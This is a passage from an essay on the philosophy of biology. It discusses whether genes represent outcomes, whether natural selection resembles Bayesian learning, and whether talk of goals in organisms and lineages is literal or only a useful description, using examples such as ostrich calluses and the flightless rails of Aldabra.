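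The comparison is helpful, but being unable to tell the strings apart proves little. A string produced by pure luck could also be identical to the other two, and Maynard Smith did not think that luck produces instructions. Whether a string contains instructions must therefore depend on its history, just as Dennett's coin machine detected different coins in Panama without any change inside it. Maynard Smith also admitted that his model does not explain where the rules of play come from. The second engineer chose both the rules and winning as the test of success.

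A 1995 experiment shows more directly why biologists speak of genetic signals. Halder and colleagues took a gene that mice need to grow eyes and activated it in the developing leg of a fruit fly. The leg grew a fly's compound eye, not a mouse's eye. Maynard Smith took the gene to be a signal to make an eye at that spot. Its effect depends on other genes that have evolved to respond to it, and he thought this dependence also makes error possible. The experiment also shows how little of the eye the gene specifies, since the fly's own cells supplied everything that made it a fly's eye.

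Maynard Smith thought the comparison with computers had not helped much, because the genome produces an animal's form too differently from the way a program works. He also called the genome a recipe rather than a blueprint. This differs significantly from Mayr's view, because a recipe can consist entirely of steps without describing the finished dish.

### What the ostrich's genes represent

Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, gives a more exact account of how DNA could represent something. He starts with the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Roughly, Shea says that a state R represents a condition C if:

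- some system, which he calls the consumer, responds to R and to alternatives to R in different ways, each with its own evolutionary function;
- C is more likely when R is present, or P(C | R) > P(C);
- this correlation helps to explain why the whole arrangement evolved;
- the response to R contributed to survival and reproduction specifically because C held.

A certain dance might send bees 250 metres toward the sun. Nectar is more likely to be there after such a dance, and flying there has benefited bees because nectar was there. So the dance represents nectar 250 metres away in that direction.

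The conditions also fit the ostrich, if the biologist C. H. Waddington was right that selection favoured genes for early calluses. Ostriches with these genes did well because their skin rubbed where the calluses grew, so a bird that has the genes now is more likely to have skin that will rub there. The consumer is the whole process of development, which responds to the genes by growing calluses. Shea concludes that the genes represent the fact that the skin will rub there, and he thinks they also carry an instruction to grow calluses there. The description would be false if ostriches changed their habits or anatomy and the skin no longer rubbed. The instruction would not be carried out if disease or poor food stopped the calluses from growing.

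This supplies much of what the third step requires, including a clear account of error. It also allows for the long and complicated route from a gene to an adult trait, because Shea requires only that the gene and the trait were correlated while selection was acting. A gene that became common by chance represents nothing in his view, however strongly it affects the body.

Critics have doubted that anything in an embryo reads its genes. Godfrey-Smith called it an "adventurous" step to treat the whole of development as a single consumer. *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* responds to Shea by denying that any acts of reading occur in development. Shea replies that cells check new DNA for copying errors and that the genetic code seems to limit the damage such errors do. He takes this as evidence that selection has improved DNA as a means of passing on traits, which would give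 development the function of responding to it. This is good evidence about copying, but weaker evidence that the whole of development counts as one reader.

Shea has another reason for treating genes as something that development reads. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators in the water, and hardly anyone objects to saying that its development uses information about predators. The ostrich embryo responds to a gene that correlates with future rubbing, much as the flea responds to a chemical that correlates with predators. Selection can also favour one source of information over the other. In 2006, Leimar and colleagues modelled a species with two possible body forms and found that it evolved to rely more on whichever predicted local conditions better, genes or environmental cues. In some conditions, it evolved to use both.

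But Shea uses "reading" to mean only reacting to something with a suitable response, and he says that development need not interpret or understand what it reads. He writes that the ostrich "knows" where its skin will rub, but says he means this in a very thin sense. Anyone who uses his account to argue that DNA is a rudimentary understanding therefore goes further than he does.

### Haig's interpreters

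The evolutionary biologist David Haig is more willing to speak of meaning. The paired essays *Haig's 'strange inversion of reasoning' (Dennett) and Making sense* (Haig and Dennett, 2017) present Haig's definition of an interpreter as a mechanism that uses information in choice. Before an input arrives, both the input and the interpreter's response are uncertain. Observation resolves what the input is, and the interpreter's action then resolves how it responds. Haig proposes that this action is the meaning of the input for that interpreter.

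The definition applies even to something as simple as a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by following messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. Haig says that for the ribosome, the meaning of the RNA is a protein. A review in *American Scientist* raises a puzzle about this. If the RNA had no meaning beforehand, it is unclear what the ribosome is interpreting, and if the protein is a further text, it would need an interpreter too. Haig can reply that interpreting creates a meaning rather than uncovering one that was already there.

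That reply makes it hard to see how an interpreter could be wrong, but the second step of the argument requires a state that can be wrong. If the RNA means whatever the ribosome does with it, a ribosome that puts the wrong amino acid into a protein has given the RNA a different meaning rather than made a mistake. Haig could say that the correct response is the one the ribosome evolved to give, but then the standard of correctness comes from the history of selection, as it does for Shea. Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, admired Haig's work on genes but thought he moved too fast over difficult questions about meaning.

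### Adaptation as knowledge

The idea that adaptation is a kind of knowledge is older than these accounts. Konrad Lorenz argued in 1941 that a horse's hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the foal is born, and that the mind's inborn ways of ordering experience suit the world for the same reason. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows by trial and the removal of error, from the amoeba to Einstein. He saw a large difference between the two, because Einstein can discard a mistaken theory, while an amoeba dies with its mistakes. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this common pattern blind variation and selective retention.

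Rolston (1999), in *Genes, Genesis and God*, applies the idea to the whole history of life. He writes that cold and warm fronts come and go, and nothing accumulates from one to the next. But in evolution "something can be learned", such as how to use sunlight or build a nerve cell, because genes store what has worked and pass it on.

Selection accumulates something that weather does not, but whether this is knowledge in the sense the argument needs depends on which of selection's products we consider. A hoof fits the ground without representing it, just as a footprint fits a foot without representing it. The genes that help to build the hoof are better candidates, because development responds to them. Lorenz argued in 1965 that development draws on information in the genes, a view that Shea says never won wide acceptance.

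Popper's ideas can also be used to argue that genes lack understanding. *Epistolution* (2024) grants that selection leaves a form of knowledge in DNA, but reserves understanding for individuals that come up with explanations and reject the ones that fail. An ostrich embryo's DNA falls well short of this standard because it contains no rival explanations of why the skin will rub. *Epistolution* nevertheless claims that every living cell has a drive to understand the world and that genes don't encode traits, but offers little evidence for either claim.

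### Selection and Bayesian updating

There is also a mathematical reason to compare evolution with learning. Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. It has the same form as the simplest equation for natural selection:

- new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood
- new share of the population = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

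The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The averages weight each hypothesis by its old probability and each variant by its old share.

Suppose a population of bacteria contains equal numbers of two variants, A and B. Each A leaves 1.2 descendants on average in the next generation, and each B leaves 0.8. The average fitness is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the share of A becomes 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1 = 0.6. In the second generation, the average fitness is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the share of A becomes 0.6 × 1.2 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.69.

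Now suppose that a coin is biased, and that we think it equally likely to land heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. These likelihoods stand in the same ratio as the fitnesses, 3 to 2, and only the ratio matters. If the coin lands heads twice in a row, our probabilities change exactly as the shares of the variants do:

| | Variant A, or a bias toward heads | Variant B, or a bias toward tails |
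|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one generation, or one head | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After two generations, or two heads | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Maynard Smith used a related idea to measure how much information selection adds to a genome. He counted the removal of half the population as one bit, the same amount we learn by ruling out half of a set of equally likely hypotheses. Each position in DNA can hold any of four bases, so selection needs about two bits to specify one position. He roughly estimated that life has existed long enough for selection to program our genome ten times over. But he recognised that the difficulties concern the meaning of genetic information rather than its quantity.

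The parallel doesn't help with meaning, because the same arithmetic describes things that obviously learn nothing and have no beliefs, such as money in investments. If we put £100 in each of two investments, and one gains 20% a year while the other loses 20%, their shares of our money go from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 after one year, and to about 0.69 and 0.31 after two.

In the case of the coin, the two hypotheses are claims about one object, and the evidence bears on which is true. A and B are claims only if we interpret them that way, for example by taking A to stand for the hypothesis that bacteria like A suit their surroundings. But a variant can also spread without making its carriers better suited to their surroundings. In fruit flies, a sperm-killing X chromosome spreads at the expense of the flies that carry it, and its share still grows in proportion to its fitness. Some variants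 do well only while they are rare, so their fitness depends on their share, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how strongly we already believe it. Chance and new mutations also change the shares in ways that don't correspond to any evidence.

Even if evolution matched Bayes' rule perfectly, that would give it something like beliefs, but not anything like goals. A forecaster can correctly update the probability of rain every hour without wanting it to rain.

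### Nagel's tadpole

Nagel objected to Woodfield that nothing in a tadpole usefully resembles a desire to become a frog. This objection also applies to the third step, because the inner state Nagel had in mind was some complex part of the tadpole's genetic material, and he thought it resembles a belief no more than it resembles a desire.

One reply is that a representation does not have to resemble a belief or a desire. Shea's account also gives the ostrich's genes a feature of each, because what they represent about rubbing can be false, like a belief, and their instruction can go unsatisfied, like a desire.

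The resemblance is limited. A rat can go on believing that a lever delivers food after it has stopped wanting the food, and Dickinson's test detects goals by separating the belief from the desire. Nobody can separate them in the ostrich's genes, because the same stretch of DNA carries both the claim and the instruction. A chick would still hatch with calluses even if we arranged for its skin never to rub against anything. By Dickinson's standard, growing calluses is more like a habit than an attempt to achieve something.

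Maynard Smith's comparison of the genome to a recipe raises another difficulty. A system that uses a representation as a target has to compare it with the current state. If the tadpole's genome is a recipe, it contains no description of a frog to compare with the tadpole. Development does correct many disturbances, as Mayr emphasised, but each correction may be a response to local signals, without any part of the tadpole representing the whole frog.

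Whether genes pass the second step depends on what "steers" means. They pass if steering only requires influencing the outcome in a way that selection has favoured. If it requires using a representation as a target, the evidence from development does not show that genes do this, and Nagel's doubt about the tadpole stands.

### Environmental causes

A gene for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, carries information about a child's limbs, because children who have it grow short arms and legs. A poor diet carries information about a child's weight in the same sense. If information is only correlation, environmental factors carry it just as genes do. Maynard Smith accepted this, but argued that genes differ because selection has shaped them for their effects, whereas fluctuations in the environment are noise.

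Griffiths replied in *Genetic Information* that a concept of information based on selection applies equally to many non-genetic factors in development. For example, the water flea's development has evolved to respond to chemical traces of predators in its environment, so those traces are not noise. Rama (2022), in *Agential Teleosemantics*, extends the point to development in general, describing it as the interaction of many sources of biological information under the control of the organism as an agent.

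Shea accepts part of this but does not count every environmental cause. If growing ostriches need a particular nutrient for healthy skin, the nutrient affects their calluses. But if it was present in all the normal environments in which the calluses evolved, development has not evolved to respond differently when it is missing, so the nutrient is not a cue for development. Shea (2011), in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, also allows that some inherited factors other than genes play the special role he gives to genes, with human imitation as one candidate.

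The objection shows that things other than genes could carry such information, but not that genes carry none. An organism might therefore have more mindless representations than the third step claims. But this makes the argument's standard for understanding very low. If any evolved response to a reliable cue involves a representation, then an insect that flies toward a light has one, and we can no longer distinguish representing an outcome from merely reacting to something. Someone who thinks that goals require understanding presumably wanted to keep that distinction.

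### A record of what worked

New Books Network's *David Haig, "From Darwin to Derrida"* presents Haig's view of genes as texts that record what has worked in the world. But a record of past success does not obviously represent a future goal.

For a single organism, a good reply is that we use records of the past as guides all the time, as when a cook follows a recipe because it worked last week. The ostrich embryo does not yet have calluses, so an instruction to grow them concerns its future even though it comes from its ancestors. The reply holds as long as the embryo's future resembles its ancestors' past. If the future turns out to be different, Shea counts the information as false, and we would expect a representation to be capable of being false.

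The argument does not work for a lineage that is changing. The rails that flew to Aldabra from Madagascar had genes that selection had favoured because they built wings capable of flight. On Shea's account, those genes carried an instruction to grow such wings. The lineage then lost the ability to fly. If its DNA represented a goal at the start, that goal was to grow wings capable of flight, which is the opposite of what happened.

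When mutations that made the wings smaller first appeared, selection had not yet acted on them, so on Shea's account they represented nothing. They acquired content only after small wings had helped the birds that had them. At each stage, the lineage's DNA represented only wings that had already done well. So even if we accept every claim about genetic representation, the DNA did not represent the loss of flight in advance. A lineage would need some other way of anticipating outcomes it had not yet reached, and evolved mutation rates and learned variation are possible candidates.

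### Organisms, gene pools and selection

The argument therefore works best for organisms. An ostrich embryo has genes with a history of selection, and processes that respond to them. But Haig's own research shows that genes within one body can promote different outcomes. In a young animal, the paternal copies of certain genes promote taking more from the mother than the maternal copies do. If both carry instructions, the animal's DNA represents two incompatible outcomes. People can have goals despite conflicting desires, so this conflict does not defeat the argument. However, a person can often weigh two desires and settle on one, and it is not clear that anything in the young animal does this with its genes.

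A gene pool, all the copies of genes in a population, is a weaker candidate. The parallel with Bayes' rule applies to the pool because it is the shares of the variants that change, and these shares do carry information. Shea compares them to a thermometer. If a cell makes two compounds in equal amounts, one of which lasts better in the cold and the other in the heat, the proportion of each in the cell's membrane will eventually indicate the temperature. Similarly, if one gene does better in the cold and another in the heat, a biologist can infer the past climate from their shares.

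The cell in Shea's example could have a mechanism that measures the proportion and responds to it, but a population of birds has nothing similar. Each bird develops according to its own genes and cannot detect how common they are in the population. Shea argues that a single bird's genes also carry information about past conditions, which supports the case for the organism. But nothing in the population uses the information in the pool as a whole to guide what it does. The next generation depends on the shares in the pool, but that doesn't show that selection uses them, since next year's balance of our two investments depends on this year's in the same way.

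Selection is the least plausible candidate for having this understanding. In Shea's account, selection produces genetic representations and organisms respond to them. Something can produce a record without understanding it, as a tree does when it lays down a narrow ring in a dry year. Mayr thought that goals were everywhere in living things, but he denied that selection has one. He wrote that selection "starts anew in every generation", often leads species into fatal dead ends, and changes what it favours so frequently that evolution moves in an irregular zigzag.

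## The case that talk of goals is a useful way of describing, and no more

Mayr and McShea both looked for something in nature that makes talk of goals true, Mayr in genetic programs and McShea in fields. Immanuel Kant had argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that people have to judge living things as if they were purposive. He took this as a guide to inquiry, not as a claim that nature has purposes.

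### Kant's natural purposes

Kant took his idea of a purpose from human making. A watchmaker's concept of a watch guides how he builds it. The parts of a living thing also seem to exist for the sake of the whole, but unlike the parts of a watch, they produce and maintain one another. A tree makes leaves, which feed it. The tree also grows by turning outside material into more of itself, and it produces other trees of its species. Kant called anything that is both cause and effect of itself in this way a natural purpose.

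This left him with a conflict. He thought scientists should try to explain everything in nature by mechanical laws, but also that no human being could explain an organism by those laws alone. He resolved this by treating both principles as regulative, meaning that they guide how we investigate nature but don't describe nature itself. A botanist should therefore take mechanical explanation as far as it will go and also ask what each part of a plant is for, and she can do both without assuming that the plant had a designer.

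Asma recalls in *Teleology Rises from the Grave* that Kant also predicted there would never be a "Newton for a blade of grass". Veit (2021) replies in *Agential thinking* that Darwin did what Kant thought impossible. Darwin did explain how something as well organised as grass could arise without anyone intending it. That undermines Kant's reason for thinking we can't do without purposive language, but not his view of what the language commits us to. Biologists can still treat organisms as purposive whenever it helps, which is how modern defenders usually justify the practice.

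### The intentional stance

Dennett gave the idea its best-known modern form. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) summarises his three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we ask what it is for and expect it to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Later researchers have tried to turn this last method into formal definitions.

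The piping plover, a small shorebird, is a good subject for the intentional stance. When a predator approaches its young, the bird pretends to have a broken wing. If the plover wants its young to be safe and believes that predators chase easy prey, we would expect it to perform where the predator can see it, move away from the young, and adjust if the predator turns back. Okasha reports that Carolyn Ristau found the display highly sensitive to the predator's position and movement. She concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. J. S. Kennedy, by contrast, thought it anthropomorphic for scientists to attribute conscious mental states to any non-human animal.

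Dennett thinks that if the intentional stance helps us study the plover, it is a mistake to ask whether the bird really wants anything or only behaves as if it did. He sees no sharp line between real and as-if goals, and thinks a thermostat differs from an adult human only in complexity. He considers this the natural view for a Darwinian, because evolution gives us no reason to expect beliefs and desires to have an essence that some creatures possess and others lack.

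This view still limits which goals we can ascribe to things. Dennett holds that the intentional stance reveals real patterns, but only when it predicts behaviour well. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the law of gravity.

Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, but says there can still be clear cases on either side. It would be a mistake to say that a *Portia* spider plans its detours, because experiments have shown that it follows a simple rule. Okasha adds that if behaviour appeared in every respect to come from beliefs and desires but did not, no experiment could detect the difference. That is true, but a better experiment often does detect a difference, as it did with the spider.

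### Goals as projections

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation in which a circle and two triangles moved in and out of a larger square. Veit reports that viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. He also describes the neuroscientist and ventriloquist Michael Graziano, who brings an orangutan puppet to his talks. The audience knows that it is a puppet but can't help sensing a mind in it.

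Okasha suggests that this kind of bias may explain why philosophers have grouped so many different processes as goal-directed. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except that each reminds us of someone aiming at something. If so, we project goals onto nature rather than discover them there. He also notes that the term "goal-directed" is uncommon in the general biological literature, which is a little surprising if it names an important biological property.

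Okasha doesn't think all goals are projections. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, he argues, then our shared ancestry and similar nervous systems give us every reason to expect the same of some other animals. He offers projection only as a possible account of the wider class of goals.

This caution is sensible, because a bias toward seeing agents does not show that no agents exist. People see faces in clouds, but most of the faces they see are real. Still, the animation shows that seeming to have a goal is poor evidence of having one.

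### Treating organisms or selection as agents

Wilson discusses the example of a cactus in a review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Biologists may say that the cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it, although nobody thinks a cactus really has strategies. Godfrey-Smith named this habit "agential thinking". Okasha distinguishes two kinds. In one, biologists treat a product of selection, usually an organism such as the cactus, as the agent. In the other, they treat selection itself as the agent, as Dennett does when he writes about what "Mother Nature" had in mind.

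Okasha thinks biologists should give up talk of Mother Nature. According to Veit, Okasha's reason is that it reinforces the common misconception that selection is a directed process leading to ever fitter and eventually perfect organisms. His objection is not simply that selection lacks beliefs and desires, since a cactus lacks them too.

Treating an organism as an agent is easier to defend, though it can also mislead. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. Okasha says we can explain this by saying the bees that eat the eggs want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, as long as we mean only to explain why the behaviour evolved. The bee itself wants nothing, and its hormones cause the behaviour. In such explanations, "goal" refers to the function of the behaviour.

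Okasha argues that it is still useful to speak of goals, because each trait has its own function, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Biologists who ascribe a goal to an organism therefore assume that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall end, the organism's fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose and says a similar one applies to people. If someone's aims conflict badly enough, or their actions keep defeating those aims, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

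Parasites can destroy this unity. When the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's climbing therefore serves the fluke, even though its foraging still serves the ant, and a biologist who looked for a single goal behind both would not understand the behaviour.

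Some genes do the same, such as the sperm killers of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, but we could not explain the killing as a way for the mouse to leave more surviving young.

Such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. For example, when an animal makes sperm or eggs, the two copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of getting into each one. Okasha concludes that treating an organism as an agent captures the real fact that its traits mostly work together, even though the psychological words are metaphors.

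Wilson doubts that biologists can use unity of purpose to decide when to stop treating an organism as an agent. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes to spread. Okasha says that sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could equally say the plant tolerates what these genes do. People remain agents despite many conflicts among their aims, so unity must be a matter of degree. That seems right, but Okasha can accept it, since describing an organism as an agent may become less useful as the conflicts within it grow.

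A lineage does poorly by this standard. Its members compete with one another, and selection usually favours traits that help individuals and their relatives, whatever happens to the lineage. If we treated the rails of Aldabra as a single agent that wanted to survive, we would expect them to have kept flight in case the sea rose. We can predict that they lost it by treating each rail as an agent trying to leave young, because no bird benefited from wings that only its distant descendants would need.

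If we said that the lineage's goal was to lose flight rather than to survive, we would be choosing that goal because we already knew what selection was doing to individual birds. Describing the lineage as an agent would therefore not help us predict anything new.

### "Darwinian paranoia"

Godfrey-Smith thinks agential thinking is something of a trap. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he borrowed Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He argued that such explanations appeal to the part of our minds that deals with social life, and that they can be almost addictive, so that once we have explained something by an agenda, a list of causes no longer satisfies us.

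He also thought this habit distorts evolutionary theory. An agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least as copies, so people who think this way look for something that persists, such as a gene. But selection does not need anything to persist, since each generation may consist of new individuals that merely resemble the old ones.

Dennett called the charge of paranoia a brilliant propaganda stroke. He had expected the book to present many cases of agential thinking misleading biologists, but he found none. He defended the intentional stance as a powerful strategic tool, but said it does not describe unvarnished facts.

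Veit tries to supply the missing cases. One concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which normally floats in broth as single cells. Mutants soon arise that make a kind of glue and form a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Other mutants then stop making glue but still benefit from the oxygen. Biologists called these cells cheats because they multiply until the mat collapses.

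In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats could also save the group, because they can detach and start new mats. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle used cheats became fitter than groups under a regime that purged them.

Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita has recommended calling the cells "producers" and "non-producers" instead. The case is suggestive, but we don't know whether neutral terms would have led anyone to the idea sooner. Veit also allows that the mistake may have been only in calling these particular cells cheats, and not in thinking of cells as agents.

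Bourrat and Barron give a clearer example. Biologists once saw worker bees as the queen's servants, there to rear her young, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her. But "control" is also an agential term, so biologists replaced a bad agential description with a better one. Both examples show that biologists can misjudge what an agent is doing, but they don't show that biologists should stop thinking about agents.

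### A relocation test

Bourrat and Barron separate two questions that people often confuse: whether something is a candidate for having goals, and whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals. They think a heart is a poor candidate, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is still a useful explanation when nobody needs a full account of muscles, nerves and the flow of fluids.

They propose a thought experiment to identify candidates for goal-directedness. We move something elsewhere in its normal environment, meaning the conditions it typically deals with. If it can keep itself going and reproduce, it is a candidate. If it can do so only when someone fits it back into a particular position in a larger system, the larger system is the better candidate.

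One of their test cases is the retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that the cell's machinery can copy into other places in the genome. An autonomous retrotransposon carries the code for the special proteins that this requires. Their results for four cases are as follows:

| What we move | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene | It generally goes uncopied elsewhere in the nucleus, because it lacks a site where copying can begin. Outside the nucleus, the cell may break it down. | No |
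| An autonomous retrotransposon | It can persist and spread copies of itself within the cell. | Yes, relative to the cell |
| A cell | Free-living cells carry on as before. Many cells from a body survive for a time and some divide, but long motor neurons cannot. | Often |
| A honeybee colony | It continues to grow and reproduce, and beekeepers routinely move hives. | Yes |

Bourrat and Barron admit that the test's result depends on which environment we choose. A retrotransposon without the code for these proteins fails by itself, but passes in a cell where other retrotransposons supply them. Passing the test also doesn't show that something has a goal. Bourrat and Barron leave open whether a candidate represents anything, and they consider only the goals of surviving and reproducing.

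Bourrat and Barron do not apply the test to a lineage, as this report does here. Two separate groups of rails settled on Aldabra and founded populations there, so the rails carried out the relocation themselves. Taken literally, the test makes the lineage a candidate for goal-directedness.

But the lineage passes only because its members do. Each rail can feed itself, and a single pair might be enough to start a population. By contrast, a worker bee on its own soon dies and cannot found a colony, so the colony can do something the worker cannot. Bourrat and Barron warn against crediting a part with a goal that belongs to the whole. It would be the reverse mistake to credit the lineage with a goal because its birds can look after themselves.

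The test also provides no evidence that flightlessness was a goal, because it covers only survival and reproduction. If anything, the loss of flight counts against the lineage, because Bourrat and Barron require a candidate to maintain its own organisation, and the rails' bodies changed considerably.

### Whether biology needs agents

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise biologists who claim that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and they would apply the word "agency" to far fewer things. They think there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains, and the other depends on a mental representation of the goal, which perhaps very few kinds of animals have.

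They argue that agency is a psychological concept, so it applies only where psychological explanations are useful, as they are for humans and possibly other primates. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that applying the concept throughout biology risks attributing hidden self-awareness to all life.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that, outside psychology and natural selection, we have no good way to tell what a system's goal is. Animals tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so if persistence and plasticity were enough to make something a goal, death would be one of their goals. If a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, we can't tell from its behaviour whether dying was its goal.

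Asking what is good for the organism may not help either. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. We have to count offspring to find out whether this behavior is adaptive, and natural selection then explains it without appeal to agency.

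DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from gradual evolution alone, but it doesn't refute Dennett's claim that there is no sharp line, because flight also has borderline cases, such as gliding. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that anyone who claims that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency needs strong evidence, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad.

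The biologist Michael Levin wants biologists to use the language of agents much more freely. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, argued that scientific caution had restricted biologists too much. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, treat a claim about a system's goal as a hypothesis about how best to predict and control the system. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter has to disturb the system and see how it responds, because watching it is not enough. Levin and Resnik count a thermostat as a simple agent, but not a piece of granite.

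Levin and Resnik take their examples mainly from growth and regeneration. Barium makes the heads of planarian flatworms degenerate, but the worms quickly grow new heads that tolerate it by increasing the activity of only a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely new source of stress for the worms, which makes it unlikely that selection prepared them for it in particular. In another experiment, a 24-hour treatment led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. They take an experimenter's ability to get such a large result with so little instruction as a sign of a good description.

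Levin and Resnik accept that molecular biology can explain all these results afterwards. But they claim that scientists made the discoveries by thinking of cells and tissues as solving problems, and that knowing about the genes and proteins had not been enough.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that talk of agency leads to no research, but it does not show that the cells have goals. Research can succeed even when the idea behind it is false. Joseph Priestley, for example, isolated oxygen while believing in phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. A small cause can also have a large and orderly effect without any goal, as when a single push topples a long row of dominoes.

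The flatworms are stronger evidence than the leg because they coped with something new. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that selection built a general feedback mechanism that also happens to work against barium. Biologists could better decide between these explanations if treating the worm as an agent led them to predict a result that a model of its feedback mechanisms did not.

### The interpreter's own goals

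Levin and Dennett recall that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser once asked the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" The joke points to a serious problem for the view that talk of goals is only a useful way of describing things. Such talk must be useful to someone, such as a biologist who wants to predict what a plover will do, and wanting to predict something is itself a goal. If she has that goal only because someone else finds it useful to ascribe it to her, then that person's goals need a further interpreter, and so on without end.

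One way to stop the regress is to say that people really do have goals. The biologist has a goal because she represents the outcome and steers toward it, whereas a cactus has one only in her description. Kant could say something similar, since he modelled purposes in nature on those of a human maker. But this solution gives up the claim that talk of goals is never more than a useful description. For people, and for any animals sufficiently like them, it returns to the view that a goal needs an agent that understands it.

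Another response is that nobody has goals. Okasha reports that the ethologist David McFarland considered our belief in our own goals a delusion programmed into us by natural selection. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues that physics rules out purposes everywhere, including in human thought. But someone who holds this view can't easily recommend talk of goals as useful, because it is unclear how anything could be useful to people who aim at nothing. They might mean only that such talk helped our ancestors reproduce, which could explain why people talk about goals but would not give scientists a reason to continue.

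People can be wrong about their own goals, which is a difficulty for the idea that they make those goals real by interpreting themselves. Veit notes that people attribute beliefs and desires to themselves after the fact to explain what they have done. If someone can be mistaken about her own goal, then her description of it is not what makes it her goal.

Dennett has a better answer, because he thinks the intentional stance picks out real patterns. Plovers were leading predators away from their young before there were people to describe them. On this view, a plover has a goal if an interpreter could usefully ascribe one to it, whether or not anyone does. The biologist's goals are also real patterns in her behaviour, so they do not need a further interpreter.

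But if these patterns exist independently of us, talk of goals is more than a useful way to describe things. Dennett's view becomes similar to McShea's and faces the same difficulty, that one pattern of behaviour can fit several goals. Dennett is willing to say that in such cases there is no fact about which goal is right. This is easier to accept for a frog than for a man who wants to meet the new mayor but not his old rival.

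Levin and Resnik face a similar choice. They say that detecting agency depends on the observer and is not objective, but also that observers can get it wrong. An observer can be wrong about a system's agency only if something about the system makes them wrong.

We can still treat the goals of a lineage as merely a useful description. A lineage does not interpret anything, so a biologist, who does have goals, can say that the rails were "trying" to lose flight without implying that their lineage had goals.

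## Whether lineages anticipate the future: mutation, simulation and experiment

When rails first settled on Aldabra, nothing in their DNA represented the loss of flight. A lineage might still anticipate its future needs if useful mutations arose more often than expected by chance. Biologists have mostly looked for this in bacteria, because a few hundred cells can have hundreds of millions of descendants within a day.

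### What "random mutation" means

When biologists call mutations random, they mean that these errors in copying or repairing DNA occur at random with respect to their effects and their value to selection (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016). A cold winter may kill mice with thin coats, but it does not make mutations for thick coats more likely. Some mutations are still more likely than others because chemical biases favour certain changes, and radiation can raise the whole mutation rate.

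This idea combines two claims that people rarely separate. The first is that an organism's present need for a mutation does not cause that mutation, and the second is that a lineage's past has not made useful mutations more likely to arise. The first can be true even if the second is false. Similarly, a die loaded to land on six helps a player when sixes win, but it will keep landing on six if the rules change so that ones win.

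### The Luria–Delbrück experiment

When a virus attacks a culture of *Escherichia coli*, it kills nearly all the bacteria and the cloudy liquid clears. Hours or days later the liquid often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. Luria and Delbruck (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, tested two explanations:

- **Acquired immunity:** every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving the attack, and survivors pass their immunity on to their offspring.
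- **Mutation:** bacteria occasionally mutate to resistance before they meet the virus, and their offspring inherit it.

Both explanations predict that the survivors' offspring will be resistant, so testing the offspring cannot distinguish between them. But they predict different amounts of variation in the number of survivors among separately grown cultures.

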